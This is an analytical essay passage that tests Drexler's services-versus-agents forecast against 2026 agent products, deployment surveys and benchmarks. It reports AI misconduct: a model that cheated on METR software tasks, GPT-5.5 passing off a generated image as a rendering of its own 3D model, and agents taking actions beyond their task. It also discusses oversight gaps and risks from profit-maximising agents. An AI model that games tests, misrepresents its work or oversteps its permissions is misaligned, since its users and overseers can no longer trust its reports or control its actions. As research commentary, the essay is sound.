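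The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who summarised Drexler's report on the forum LessWrong, sided with Gwern overall but gave a good reply to his argument. Shah argued that in Drexler's world, some services would improve the cognition of others, so they could get the benefits Gwern describes without becoming AGI agents. Most of Gwern's examples fit this reply, because choosing the next training image or the shape of a network is a limited job with a measurable result. Drexler also expected developers to train systems through exploration, and argued in section 7 of his report that open-ended learning can produce skills for bounded tasks. Gwern's argument would count against Drexler if a system had to keep exploring indefinitely to do its job well.

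### The replies of 2019

After several conversations with Drexler, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo responded in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thought Drexler faced a dilemma because powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo doubted that services would combine well because many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, drawing on conversations, essays and background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would hold that understanding and share it with another that wrote the comments. He didn't object to modules as such, but he expected modules with roles that people specify, or even understand, to be outcompeted by whatever arrangement training finds. He also observed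 that people use mostly the same mental faculties for very different jobs. If services needed similar faculties too, merging them would be more efficient, especially if the merged system could pick up new tasks without retraining.

Shah drew a similar lesson from deep learning, where end-to-end training, which optimises a whole system at once, had beaten more structured approaches in computer vision and language processing. In an email exchange that Shah published in part, Drexler replied that an AGI agent looks more integrated and efficient only because people picture it as a simple box and forget how much mechanism the box has to contain. He may be right that the mechanism is just as complex, but which version performs better depends on whether training can find a better arrangement than engineers can.

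Ngo also expected competition to push people out. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The separate systems would then merge into one, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Even without a merger, some service would have to combine the others for new jobs and see complex plans through, and Ngo doubted that developers could keep such an overseer focused on the short term. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether divided systems can compete.

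In the comments under Shah's summary, the computer scientist Wei Dai doubted that services would come early enough for people to prepare defences against dangerous agents. Dai asked why someone wouldn't build an agent as soon as services made it possible, by connecting a plan maker to a plan executer and giving them internet access. Shah answered that Drexler probably wouldn't call the combined system an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained it as a whole to pursue a long-term goal, and its behaviour would depend on what somebody asked the plan maker to do. Dai's design is fairly close to current agent products. If Shah was right, such a product could fulfil Dai's prediction and still be a service in Drexler's sense.

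The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, raised the possibility that agents are easier to produce than services. Developers might train a broad reasoner in simulated worlds, much as AlphaGo trained on simulated games. Agent-like drives could then emerge, as they did in evolution, and the developers might not recognise them or might see no problem with them. Alexander also asked how long AI could do without active sampling, or deciding what to look at or read next, which is close to Gwern's point about learning. He thought there would be pressure to build open-ended agents because they would be more effective, and said he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed.

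These critics accepted much of Drexler's model. Ngo and Shah largely agreed that services would come first but doubted that separate services would keep their lead. Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. He imagined systems that learned from court documents to imitate lawyers, without understanding law as people do. Shah expected services to come first because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computation. Integrated systems would then gradually replace them as computation, data and model capacity grew. He thought it reasonable to predict that these integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks instead of searching broadly for long-term plans. Alexander agreed that the agents Bostrom feared would have to be very different from the AI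 of 2019, but reached no firm conclusion.

### Agents that make money for their owners

Most of these arguments depend on agents doing useful work better. But an open-ended agent might also be worth a great deal to its owner without doing anything useful for anyone else. Suppose somebody tells an agent to earn as much as it can, and it buys up concert tickets for resale or trades a fraction of a second ahead of slower investors. Economists call this rent-seeking, because the owner gains wealth at other people's expense without creating any. The owner still has a strong reason to run the agent. Comprehensive services could meet every need of the productive economy and leave this demand unmet.

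This is a problem for the argument of section 12, which works only if what is valuable to people in general is also what makes money for the builder. A defender could reply that a trading program with a fixed budget and a daily stopping time also makes money, and its owner can restart it the next morning. The open-ended agent's advantage would then be its ability to find new sources of income without being told where to look. That advantage might shrink as rivals deployed their own agents, though each owner might then have to keep running one to avoid falling behind.

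In section 14.8, Drexler discusses the danger that coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour nobody intended, and he recommends studying both how to design stable systems and how agents behave. He adds that the "money-maximizers" people might build on purpose present "particularly difficult problems". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that a merged system with a goal like maximising shareholder value would be dangerous, and considered this threat more relevant than others. Drexler could consistently hold that incentives to build AGI agents are weak in general and that a few people will build money-maximisers anyway. But companies already try to make as much money as they can, so more than a few people may want such an agent.

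### What each side implied about products in 2026

None of these writers gave a date, and they wrote mostly about superintelligent systems, so any prediction for 2026 is an inference from their arguments. The table lists the main differences.

| Feature of the products | Drexler's model | The critics' arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | People drop approval steps where speed matters but keep choosing goals and strategy | People drop approval steps more widely (Gwern), and eventually stop setting strategy (Ngo) |
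| Broad ability | Developers combine specialists that they can test separately | Integrated systems take over from separate services (Ngo, Shah) |
| Exploration | Developers use it in training and then release stable products for particular tasks | Systems that choose their own data and experiments pull ahead (Gwern) |
| Timing | Services come well before open-ended agents of the same level | Somebody quickly assembles an agent from the services (Dai) |
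| Open-ended goals | They add little for most customers | Competition rewards them, especially where the goal is profit (Ngo) |

Drexler and his critics both expected agents to be useful, and expected people to let them act without approval when speed matters. They also agreed that somebody would probably build AGI agents unless others prevented it. A coding agent that takes a request, runs tests, fixes a bug and stops is consistent with both forecasts. It is much harder to reconcile with Karnofsky's forecast, in which advanced AI would by default have displayed the fix and left the user to apply it.

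## Deciding whether an agent product is a bounded service

Many agent products sold since 2024 can fix a single bug and stop, but they can also take on jobs with no obvious end, so anyone scoring the forecast needs a way to tell the two apart.

Drexler did not write a test for this, but he listed what makes a task bounded. In section 23 of his report he describes conventional engineering objectives as bounded in purpose, scope of action, allocated resources and permissible side effects, and elsewhere he adds time. He also contrasts engineered systems with living things, which have to exist continuously and change themselves in order to survive. A program can start when somebody needs it, do one job and leave any improvement to its developers. These passages suggest six questions about an agent product:

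1. Who sets the goal?
2. Is the scope fixed, both for the job and for the actions the system may take to do it?
3. Do time and budget have caps?
4. Does memory persist from one task to the next?
5. Does the system change itself, either its model or the instructions it follows?
6. Does it start work unasked?

Scope, caps and self-modification matter most because they separate a service from an AGI agent in Drexler's sense. Memory and unprompted starts are much weaker evidence. A smoke alarm starts without a prompt, and a bank's fraud filter runs for years and keeps records of past transactions, but both do limited jobs. Memory and unprompted starts matter mainly because they can join many short tasks into one long one.

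### Five cases

The answers in the table describe a common set-up of each product, and customers can change several of them in the settings.

| Question | Coding agent, one ticket | Computer-use agent, one purchase | Assistant such as OpenClaw | Team of agents, several days | Agent running a shop (Project Vend) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The user | The user | The user, through standing instructions | The user sets the job, and a lead agent sets the subtasks | The developer, who asks for profit |
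| Is the job's scope fixed? | Yes | Yes | Often not | Yes for a project, no for a queue that refills | No |
| What limits the actions? | Sandbox and permissions | Approval at payment, in some products | Standing permissions | Permissions for each agent | The shop's tools |
| Are time and budget capped? | The job ends by itself, and further caps are optional | Only if the user names a price | Usually no end date | Sometimes | Cash and shelf space, but no end date in the published instructions |
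| Does memory persist? | Little, beyond project files | Little | Yes | Yes, within the job | Yes, in notes |
| Does it change itself? | No | No | Only its memory files | Only its plan | Only its notes |
| Does it start unasked? | No | No | Yes | Yes, within the job | Yes |
| Result | Bounded service | Bounded service if the user limits the spending | Depends on the standing instruction | Depends on who can add work | Open-ended goal with limited means |

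A ticket is a written request for one repair or change to a piece of software. It gives the agent a goal and a natural stopping point, but the actions the agent is permitted to take may still be unbounded. An agent that has to correct one line of code may have a command line that can also delete files, install programs or, with internet access, send data elsewhere. The ticket does not mention these actions, so the sandbox and permission settings have to limit them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keep those boundaries in place when the agent changes its plan.

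Users also leave part of the job's definition to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to attribute each decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, from October 2025 to April 2026, to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, which include what to do and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. So the person usually, but not always, decides where the task ends. The study covered only interactive sessions, though Anthropic acknowledges that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. People probably make fewer of the decisions there.

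A purchase also has a clear end, but its effects outlast the task because the money has gone and the seller may refuse a return. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT agent needs the user's approval at checkout, while Perplexity's browser, Comet, carries on by itself once the user has given it a task. The only limits on an order placed through Comet may therefore be the user's wording and whatever the payment card allows.

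Requiring users to approve an agent's actions limits the agent less than it appears to. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which permission prompts showed participants actions that went beyond what the agent's task required. Participants who relied on case-by-case approval allowed 96 of 238 such actions, or 40.3%. Among the first 94 participants analysed, those who wrote their own policies in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions one by one.

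An agent can also act without approvals and still have a limited job. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents listed items for sale, made offers and closed deals for people in the company's internal Slack, without asking their owners for approval. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and people exchanged real goods based on the deals made in one of them. The setting limited each agent's job to trading a set of belongings in a market that Anthropic had set up.

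OpenClaw is harder to classify. Each scheduled wake-up is a short, bounded task, but all the wake-ups share a memory, and its permissions last until the owner withdraws them. The owner can also give it a task with no set end, such as monitoring an inbox.

An agent's job can be bounded even if it has no end date. An assistant told to flag urgent emails will at some point have done enough for the day, but an agent told to earn as much as possible can always do more. Both kinds of job appear in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Claude. Claude rated groups of similar calls for autonomy from 1 to 10. Monitoring email for urgent business messages scored 7.5, and trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. The scores are almost the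 same, but only the trading has a goal that can absorb unlimited effort.

Memory also makes the assistant harder to classify. Drexler suggested that developers control what a system retains by returning it to an earlier saved state, but people want a personal assistant partly because it remembers them. An assistant that writes notes and later follows them also changes its own behaviour, even though its model stays the same. This is a very mild form of self-modification, though an owner can open the files and delete a note.

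Standing permissions are harder to supervise. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems, along with five commercial agents. It found that most of the commercial agents let users edit or revoke earlier permissions. But for users who did not want constant requests, these products tended to offer only AI guardrails, which are automated checks that users cannot always control.

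A team of agents can work for days on a bounded task, such as moving a large program to a new programming language. The same software can also work through a list of tasks that never runs out. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, by the engineer Addy Osmani, describes orchestrators that turn a backlog, issue tracker or schedule into continuous work, so that people step in only when something fails. Each item on the list may still have its own scope, budget and end.

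Whether the whole job ends depends on where new items come from. Suppose that a team starts with one task, and that each finished task leads the agents to add *r* new ones on average, perhaps because they notice another bug. The expected total number of tasks is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*), provided that *r* is less than 1.

If each task leads to an average of *r* new ones, a team that starts with one task can expect to do two in total when *r* is 0.5 and ten when *r* is 0.9. Once *r* reaches 1, the expected total has no limit, although each task is still bounded. Repeated bounded tasks with a shared memory can therefore add up to an open-ended role that nobody asked for. A cap on total spending or a rule that only people may add tasks stops the growth.

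Drexler would probably reply that the coordinating work is bounded too. In section 19 he lists consulting users, choosing and configuring services, monitoring quality and upgrading systems, and says that all of these are limited in scope and duration. That is true of each piece of work, but a chain of such pieces may never stop. The length of a single run is weak evidence of whether the whole chain will end, since a week-long rewrite of a program ends, while a maintenance team made up of ten-minute jobs may continue indefinitely.

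Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) comes closest to the sort of system that Drexler considered unnecessary. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes part of its instructions, according to which Claude owned a vending machine, had the task to "generate profits from it", and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claude could search the web, talk to customers through Slack, control prices and keep notes.

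A shop can always make more profit, and Drexler warned that unconstrained profit maximisation by autonomous corporations could create enormous risks. The shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* was tightly constrained, with a small cash balance, a few shelves and instructions that discouraged oversized orders. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says the shop lost money and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The news site The Decoder reported that newer models and better tools later made it profitable, though people could still manipulate it and it still made legal errors. The first shopkeeper was harmless partly because it was incompetent, so a much better one would test whether the cash limit and the short list of tools were enough.

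None of the five systems retrains its own model. Some are open-ended because of how their goals are worded and because they have no stopping point, and the person who sets up the agent controls both.

### Steps, permissions and supervision in practice

Most companies seem to set tight limits on their agents. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Sixty respondents reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. The number was at most ten for 68% of these agents and fewer than five for 47%.

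In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, the team had laid out the sequence of work in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurers' approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks. It handles each subtask by itself but cannot change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox with rigorous automated checks. Other teams restricted what the agent could do. For example, an agent that investigates faults in live systems can read data and write bug reports, but only an engineer can change the systems.

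This supports the view that agents are bounded services, but many of the systems are closer to workflows than to agent products, because programmers chose the order of the steps. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably leans towards their professional networks. They attribute the limits mainly to reliability, since teams gave up some capability to keep control of the results. If so, companies may relax the limits as models make fewer mistakes, though Pan and colleagues think human involvement could still last as a deliberate design principle.

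Staufer and colleagues sampled the other end of the market, choosing 30 widely used general-purpose products that were available by the end of 2025 and could work with little oversight. They rated autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. Ordinary chat assistants ranged from level 1 to level 3, and browser agents operated at levels 4 and 5. On business platforms, an employee sets up the agent at level 1 or 2, with the AI helping, and the finished agent then often runs at levels 3 to 5. For six of the 30 products, an event such as a new email or a database change can start the agent, and nobody takes part while it works. Starting work without being asked is therefore an ordinary feature of business software, which is another reason to give it little weight in the test.

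Outsiders can find out much less about the limits on these products. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of the 30 products. Four products that run autonomously had no documented stop option. Nine documented a sandbox or a similar form of isolation, and nine documented no guardrails. Of the 240 entries on safety in the index, 135 had no public information. The researchers relied on published material and did not test the products, so some products may have undocumented safeguards. But a buyer often cannot answer the second and third questions of the test from the documentation.

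In usage data from 2026, most runs are still short. Anthropic's data put the median turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it stops, at about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened slightly. *87% Agent, 13% Human* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises data on 13.5 million sessions with GitHub's coding tool, Copilot. The median session had 3 user turns and 13 tool calls and took 4.2 minutes. The means were 6.1 user turns, 43.6 tool calls and 62.6 minutes, or about seven tool calls per user turn. The typical amount of work between human messages is thus close to the ten steps that most of Pan's respondents reported, though a minority of sessions run far longer.

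People are also giving agents larger jobs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of Codex users gave it a task that would take a person over an hour. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) adds that 25.6% of a sample of individual users had delegated work that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated these durations, and the sample included only people who let OpenAI train on their queries. The figures measure human working time, not how long Codex ran unsupervised. A task with a clear end is equally bounded whether it takes ten minutes or eight hours.

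Supervision changes as users gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without approving individual actions about 20% of the time, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but it depends on users watching, and practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that time and fatigue affected how closely they monitored an agent.

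Among the tool calls from customers' own agents, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible. People were involved in 67% of calls for complex work, where an agent has the most room to choose its own steps, compared with 87% for the simplest work. Claude judged each tool call on its own, so all these figures may miss reviews that happened later.

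### Services with a loop inside, or agents sold by the task

The best argument for calling these products services is that Drexler defined services by what they do for the customer, and a loop is only a way of implementing one. He advised starting from the desired behaviour and then asking how to implement it. A customer who hands over a ticket and gets back a tested fix has received a bounded result, however many steps the software took.

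*Agentic Services Computing* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a programme for engineers. A traditional web service performs fixed operations through a stable interface. An ordinary agent can plan and act, but it lacks the features that make a service manageable, such as a stable identity, contractual limits, records of what it did and points at which people can intervene. The paper defines an agentic service as an autonomous agent that has these features and works under explicit constraints towards goals somebody has delegated or authorised.

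Their definition is wider than Drexler's. It requires that people can monitor and audit the agent, but not that the agent's job ends. An agent that runs a shop for profit indefinitely would qualify if it kept good records. Monitoring and auditing make an open-ended agent safer to use, but they don't make its task bounded.

People who see these products as general agents sold by the task can point to the system rather than the job it does. Drexler expected developers to strip out abilities that a task did not need, because they cost money to run. He wrote that an efficient translator would never plan a vehicle's path. Agent products have not developed that way. Anthropic launched Claude Code together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and within months it had put the same model in charge of the shop. The new job required new instructions and different tools, but not a specialized model. On this view,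 the limits on an agent are in the request, the permissions and the account balance, and somebody can change all of them in a few minutes.

Drexler's definition of a service applies to the job as someone has set it up. But part of his case for safety relies on systems that can't do much outside their task, and a general-purpose model with a command line doesn't offer that protection. He also expected open-ended autonomy to add little value. That claim is best scored job by job, because the same Claude Code subscription can pay for work on a single ticket one day and on a queue that refills itself the next. Only the queue comes close to open-ended autonomy, but a sales figure for the subscription counts both.

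## Measuring whether autonomy improves results

Scoring the value claim for each job requires knowing how much of an agent's success comes from its freedom to choose its own steps. A fair test keeps the model fixed and varies only that freedom, but most published benchmark gains come from comparisons that change both. Devin, for instance, differed from the earlier systems it beat on SWE-bench in much more than its freedom.

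Let *P*(*m*, *f*) be the success rate of model *m* when it has freedom *f*. If a company replaces an old model in a restricted setup with a new model in a free one, the total gain is

*P*(*m*₂, *f*₂) − *P*(*m*₁, *f*₁) = [*P*(*m*₂, *f*₂) − *P*(*m*₂, *f*₁)] + [*P*(*m*₂, *f*₁) − *P*(*m*₁, *f*₁)].

When a new agent product has both more autonomy and a better model, its improvement over the old product combines the gains from each, and companies usually publish only the total. Separating the two gains requires running the new model under the old restrictions, which a company selling agents has little reason to do. The result applies only to that model, because autonomy may help a strong model and hurt a weak one.

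### Fixed steps against free choice in software repair

The clearest comparison comes from software repair. *Agentless* (2024) describes a program that repairs code in three fixed phases. First, a language model locates the fault, narrowing from files to functions to lines. The model then writes several candidate patches, and finally the program tests them and picks one. The model cannot choose tools or make its own plan, so Agentless is a workflow.

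Agentless solved 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite (32%) for about $0.70 each, the best score of any open-source system at the time. SWE-agent, an agent that could search and edit files freely, solved about 18% with the same model, GPT-4o. The added freedom therefore lowered the score, probably because 2024 models often made bad choices. An agent that settles on the wrong file early can use up the rest of its budget there.

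The result didn't last long. In January 2025, OpenAI's system card for a newer model, o3-mini, gave its scores on SWE-bench Verified in two setups. The model solved 39% of the problems inside Agentless and 61% with tools that let it edit and debug repeatedly. That puts the gain from autonomy at 22 percentage points, although OpenAI ran the two tests on slightly different versions of the model and had designed the tools itself.

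One reason for the reversal may be that an agent can use testing and analysis tools while it works, whereas Agentless runs tests only after the model has written its patches. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2025) attributes much of a software agent's ability to such tools. Another reason may be that developers increasingly train models to use tools in a loop, and a workflow takes such a model out of those conditions. The comparison is fair from a buyer's point of view, because a buyer gets the model as its developer trained it, but it doesn't measure how well a model trained for the three phases would have done.

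### One agent against several

A developer can also vary a system's freedom by adding agents that plan, delegate and talk to one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked independently and pooled their answers. In another, a central agent assigned the work. In the other two, agents talked directly to each other, with or without a coordinator. The experiment covered 180 combinations of team, model and task, with the same tools and matched token budgets.

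Teams of agents did best when the job split into separate parts. On financial analysis, where different agents can study revenue, costs and competitors at the same time, a centrally directed team scored 80.9% higher than one agent. On web research, agents that talked directly to each other gained 9.2%, and a centrally directed team gained almost nothing. On a planning test that involves crafting items in Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Each crafting step changes the materials available for the next, so each agent has to know what the others have just done.

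The teams also helped less as the single agent got better. Once one agent could solve about 45% of a set of tasks, adding more tended to bring little improvement or make the results worse. Errors spread most when nobody checked the agents' work. By the paper's measure, independent agents multiplied errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents with a central coordinator.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) observes that the earlier experiment matched its budgets on average, at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, and that its report describes no software-enforced limit on each run. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average and the centrally directed team took 27.7. That left the single agent about 670 reasoning tokens per turn and the team about 170, which may partly explain why teams did badly on long chains of dependent steps.

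Choosing which tokens to count is also a problem. In the follow-up paper's pilot, a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. A cap on all tokens would mostly penalize teams for reading the same instructions several times, so the follow-up paper caps only the tokens that agents write and reports reading separately as a deployment cost. Customers pay for both, and a team that looks efficient under this cap can still produce a much larger bill.

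Whether to split a budget is partly a mathematical question. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes it with an exponent β for how quickly a single agent improves as it gets more of the budget. A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose an agent with budget *x* produces an answer whose signal has strength *x*^β. If *n* agents share a budget *B*, each produces a signal of strength (*B*/*n*)^β, and averaging *n* independent answers strengthens the result by √*n*. The combined strength is

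*B*^β · *n*^(1/2 − β),

which grows with *n* only if β is below 1/2. So a team is worth having when a single agent has already reached strongly diminishing returns.

Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so assuming independent errors probably overstates the benefit of averaging. If the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, averaging the results of *n* agents improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √(*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)) instead of √*n*, and this factor never exceeds 1/√ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand agents would improve the ratio by only about 41%.

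*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) had teams of agents of various sizes develop applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. Tokens per agent rose in larger teams, so going from eight agents to sixteen more than doubled total token use. These token counts don't show that eight agents built better applications than one.

### Two setups for the same model on ARC-AGI-3

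Changing the scaffold can change a score even if the model has just as much freedom. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need. Its creator, the ARC Prize Foundation, originally ran every model in the same simple scaffold so that differences between scores would reflect the models.

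*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) found that two features of this scaffold lowered the score of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, the method Codex uses to shorten a long history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

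According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings makes the comparison between models fair. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's scores on games the public cannot see, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives several later models' scores on those games. The table gives the best score in each setup.

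| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard setup with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Comparing one company's adapted score with another's standard score could therefore give the wrong ranking.

The gap of 30 points or more mostly reflects memory rather than the value of autonomy, because the model chooses every move in both setups. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra has to write down anything it will need later, and its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. In the adapted setup, which preserves its reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting and used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both setups solved.

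The standard setup also measures the gain from a better model unusually cleanly, because ARC Prize did not change the scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, a gain of about 55 points with no increase in freedom to act.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures the length of task that an agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* begins with people. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of its tasks, most of which involve software, and then has each agent attempt them. It fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time *t*. The curve can be written as

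*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*a*),

where *a* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is one half, so *H* is the 50% time horizon.

An eight-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take people eight hours. OpenAI's estimates for Codex tasks are also in human working time. An agent with horizon *H* succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length *H*/4^(1/*a*). If *a* is 1, that length is two hours for an eight-hour horizon.

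METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour. In February 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but it acknowledged in a progress report (METR, 2026) that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Developers have since released much stronger models, and a suite of mostly short tasks can show little about them except that they exceed its range.

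Time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. In early 2026, a similar calculation based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, gave horizons almost four times as long as METR's. Agents can also cheat, so a model's horizon depends on whether the evaluator counts those runs as successes. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same environment.

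METR runs every model in an agent loop with a constant, high level of freedom, so the rise in time horizons mainly reflects better models. In early 2026, METR tried replacing its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex and found no clear improvement. This differs from the result on ARC-AGI-3, perhaps because METR's scaffolds did not have the same trouble with memory.

### Trials with software developers

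Benchmarks leave out the person who gives the instructions and checks the work. METR tested people working with AI in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers from major open-source projects supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, each small enough to finish in an hour or two. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to contribute, and they were using early-2025 models.

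METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In contrast to the first trial, METR estimated that developers finished tasks faster with AI. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

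METR doesn't trust these estimates much, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. If AI halved the time for half of a developer's tasks and made no difference to the rest, and the developer held back every task it sped up, the trial would find no effect. Time also became harder to record because some developers had several agents working at once. METR concluded that AI probably sped up open-source developers by late 2025 but that the trial couldn't measure by how much, and it decided to change the design.

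Asking people how much faster they are is a poor substitute for measuring it. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median threefold increase in their speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects that this is because they remember how far the developers in its first trial misjudged their own speed.

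Both trials compared work with AI to work without it. People in the AI group were free to use a chat window or an agent, so the results don't separate the effect of assistants from that of agents. Separating them would take a third group that could use the same model only as an assistant.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on complete jobs from the freelance market. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that it has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, with over 6,000 hours of professional work. According to Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety, the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good.

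The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in 2025. In the latest results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, or about 38 projects. Agents still fall short of paying clients' standards on most projects, though the best score has risen more than sixfold in under a year.

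The rise from 2.5% has several causes, and nobody can now separate their effects. The newer agents ran in Claude Code or Codex, on a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. They had a generous budget and up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent, called a critic, reviewed each piece of work and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety says the critic improves results but doesn't say by how much.

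Comparing the two newest Claude models gives a better idea of what the model itself contributes. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both had Claude Code and the critic, but Fable 5 succeeded almost twice as often. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, but Fable 5 also costs more per token, and the evaluators set both limits so that few projects would reach them.

The human judges were essential. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on earlier models, but it gave Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.3% from people. In one project, GPT-5.5 passed off a picture from an image generator as a rendering of its malformed 3D model. A judge that doesn't open the 3D file misses this. Any comparison of freer and more restricted agents that relies on automatic grading could be wrong in the same way, particularly if the freer agent has more opportunity to produce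 work that only looks right.

The time horizon also describes these projects poorly, because it relies on a logistic curve in which success falls as tasks take people longer. Success on these projects did not fall as the human working time increased. Agents finished some digital art and coding that would take a person hours in minutes, but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

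Even an agent with a high score would fall short of replacing a freelancer. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The client has already decided what to ask for and written it down.

### Consequences for the value and composition claims

The software repair results are the best evidence that autonomy itself adds value. Letting the model choose its steps was a disadvantage in 2024, but a few months later it produced a gain of about 22 points. In other cases, such as GPT-6 Astra on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup and Fable 5 on freelance projects, most of the improvement that can be isolated comes from the better model.

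These experiments give limited evidence about the value claim because every task in them is bounded, such as fixing a reported bug, finishing a game or producing what a client's brief describes. Both the workflow and the agent are therefore services in Drexler's terms. None of the studies compared them with an agent that had the same model and budget but an open-ended goal.

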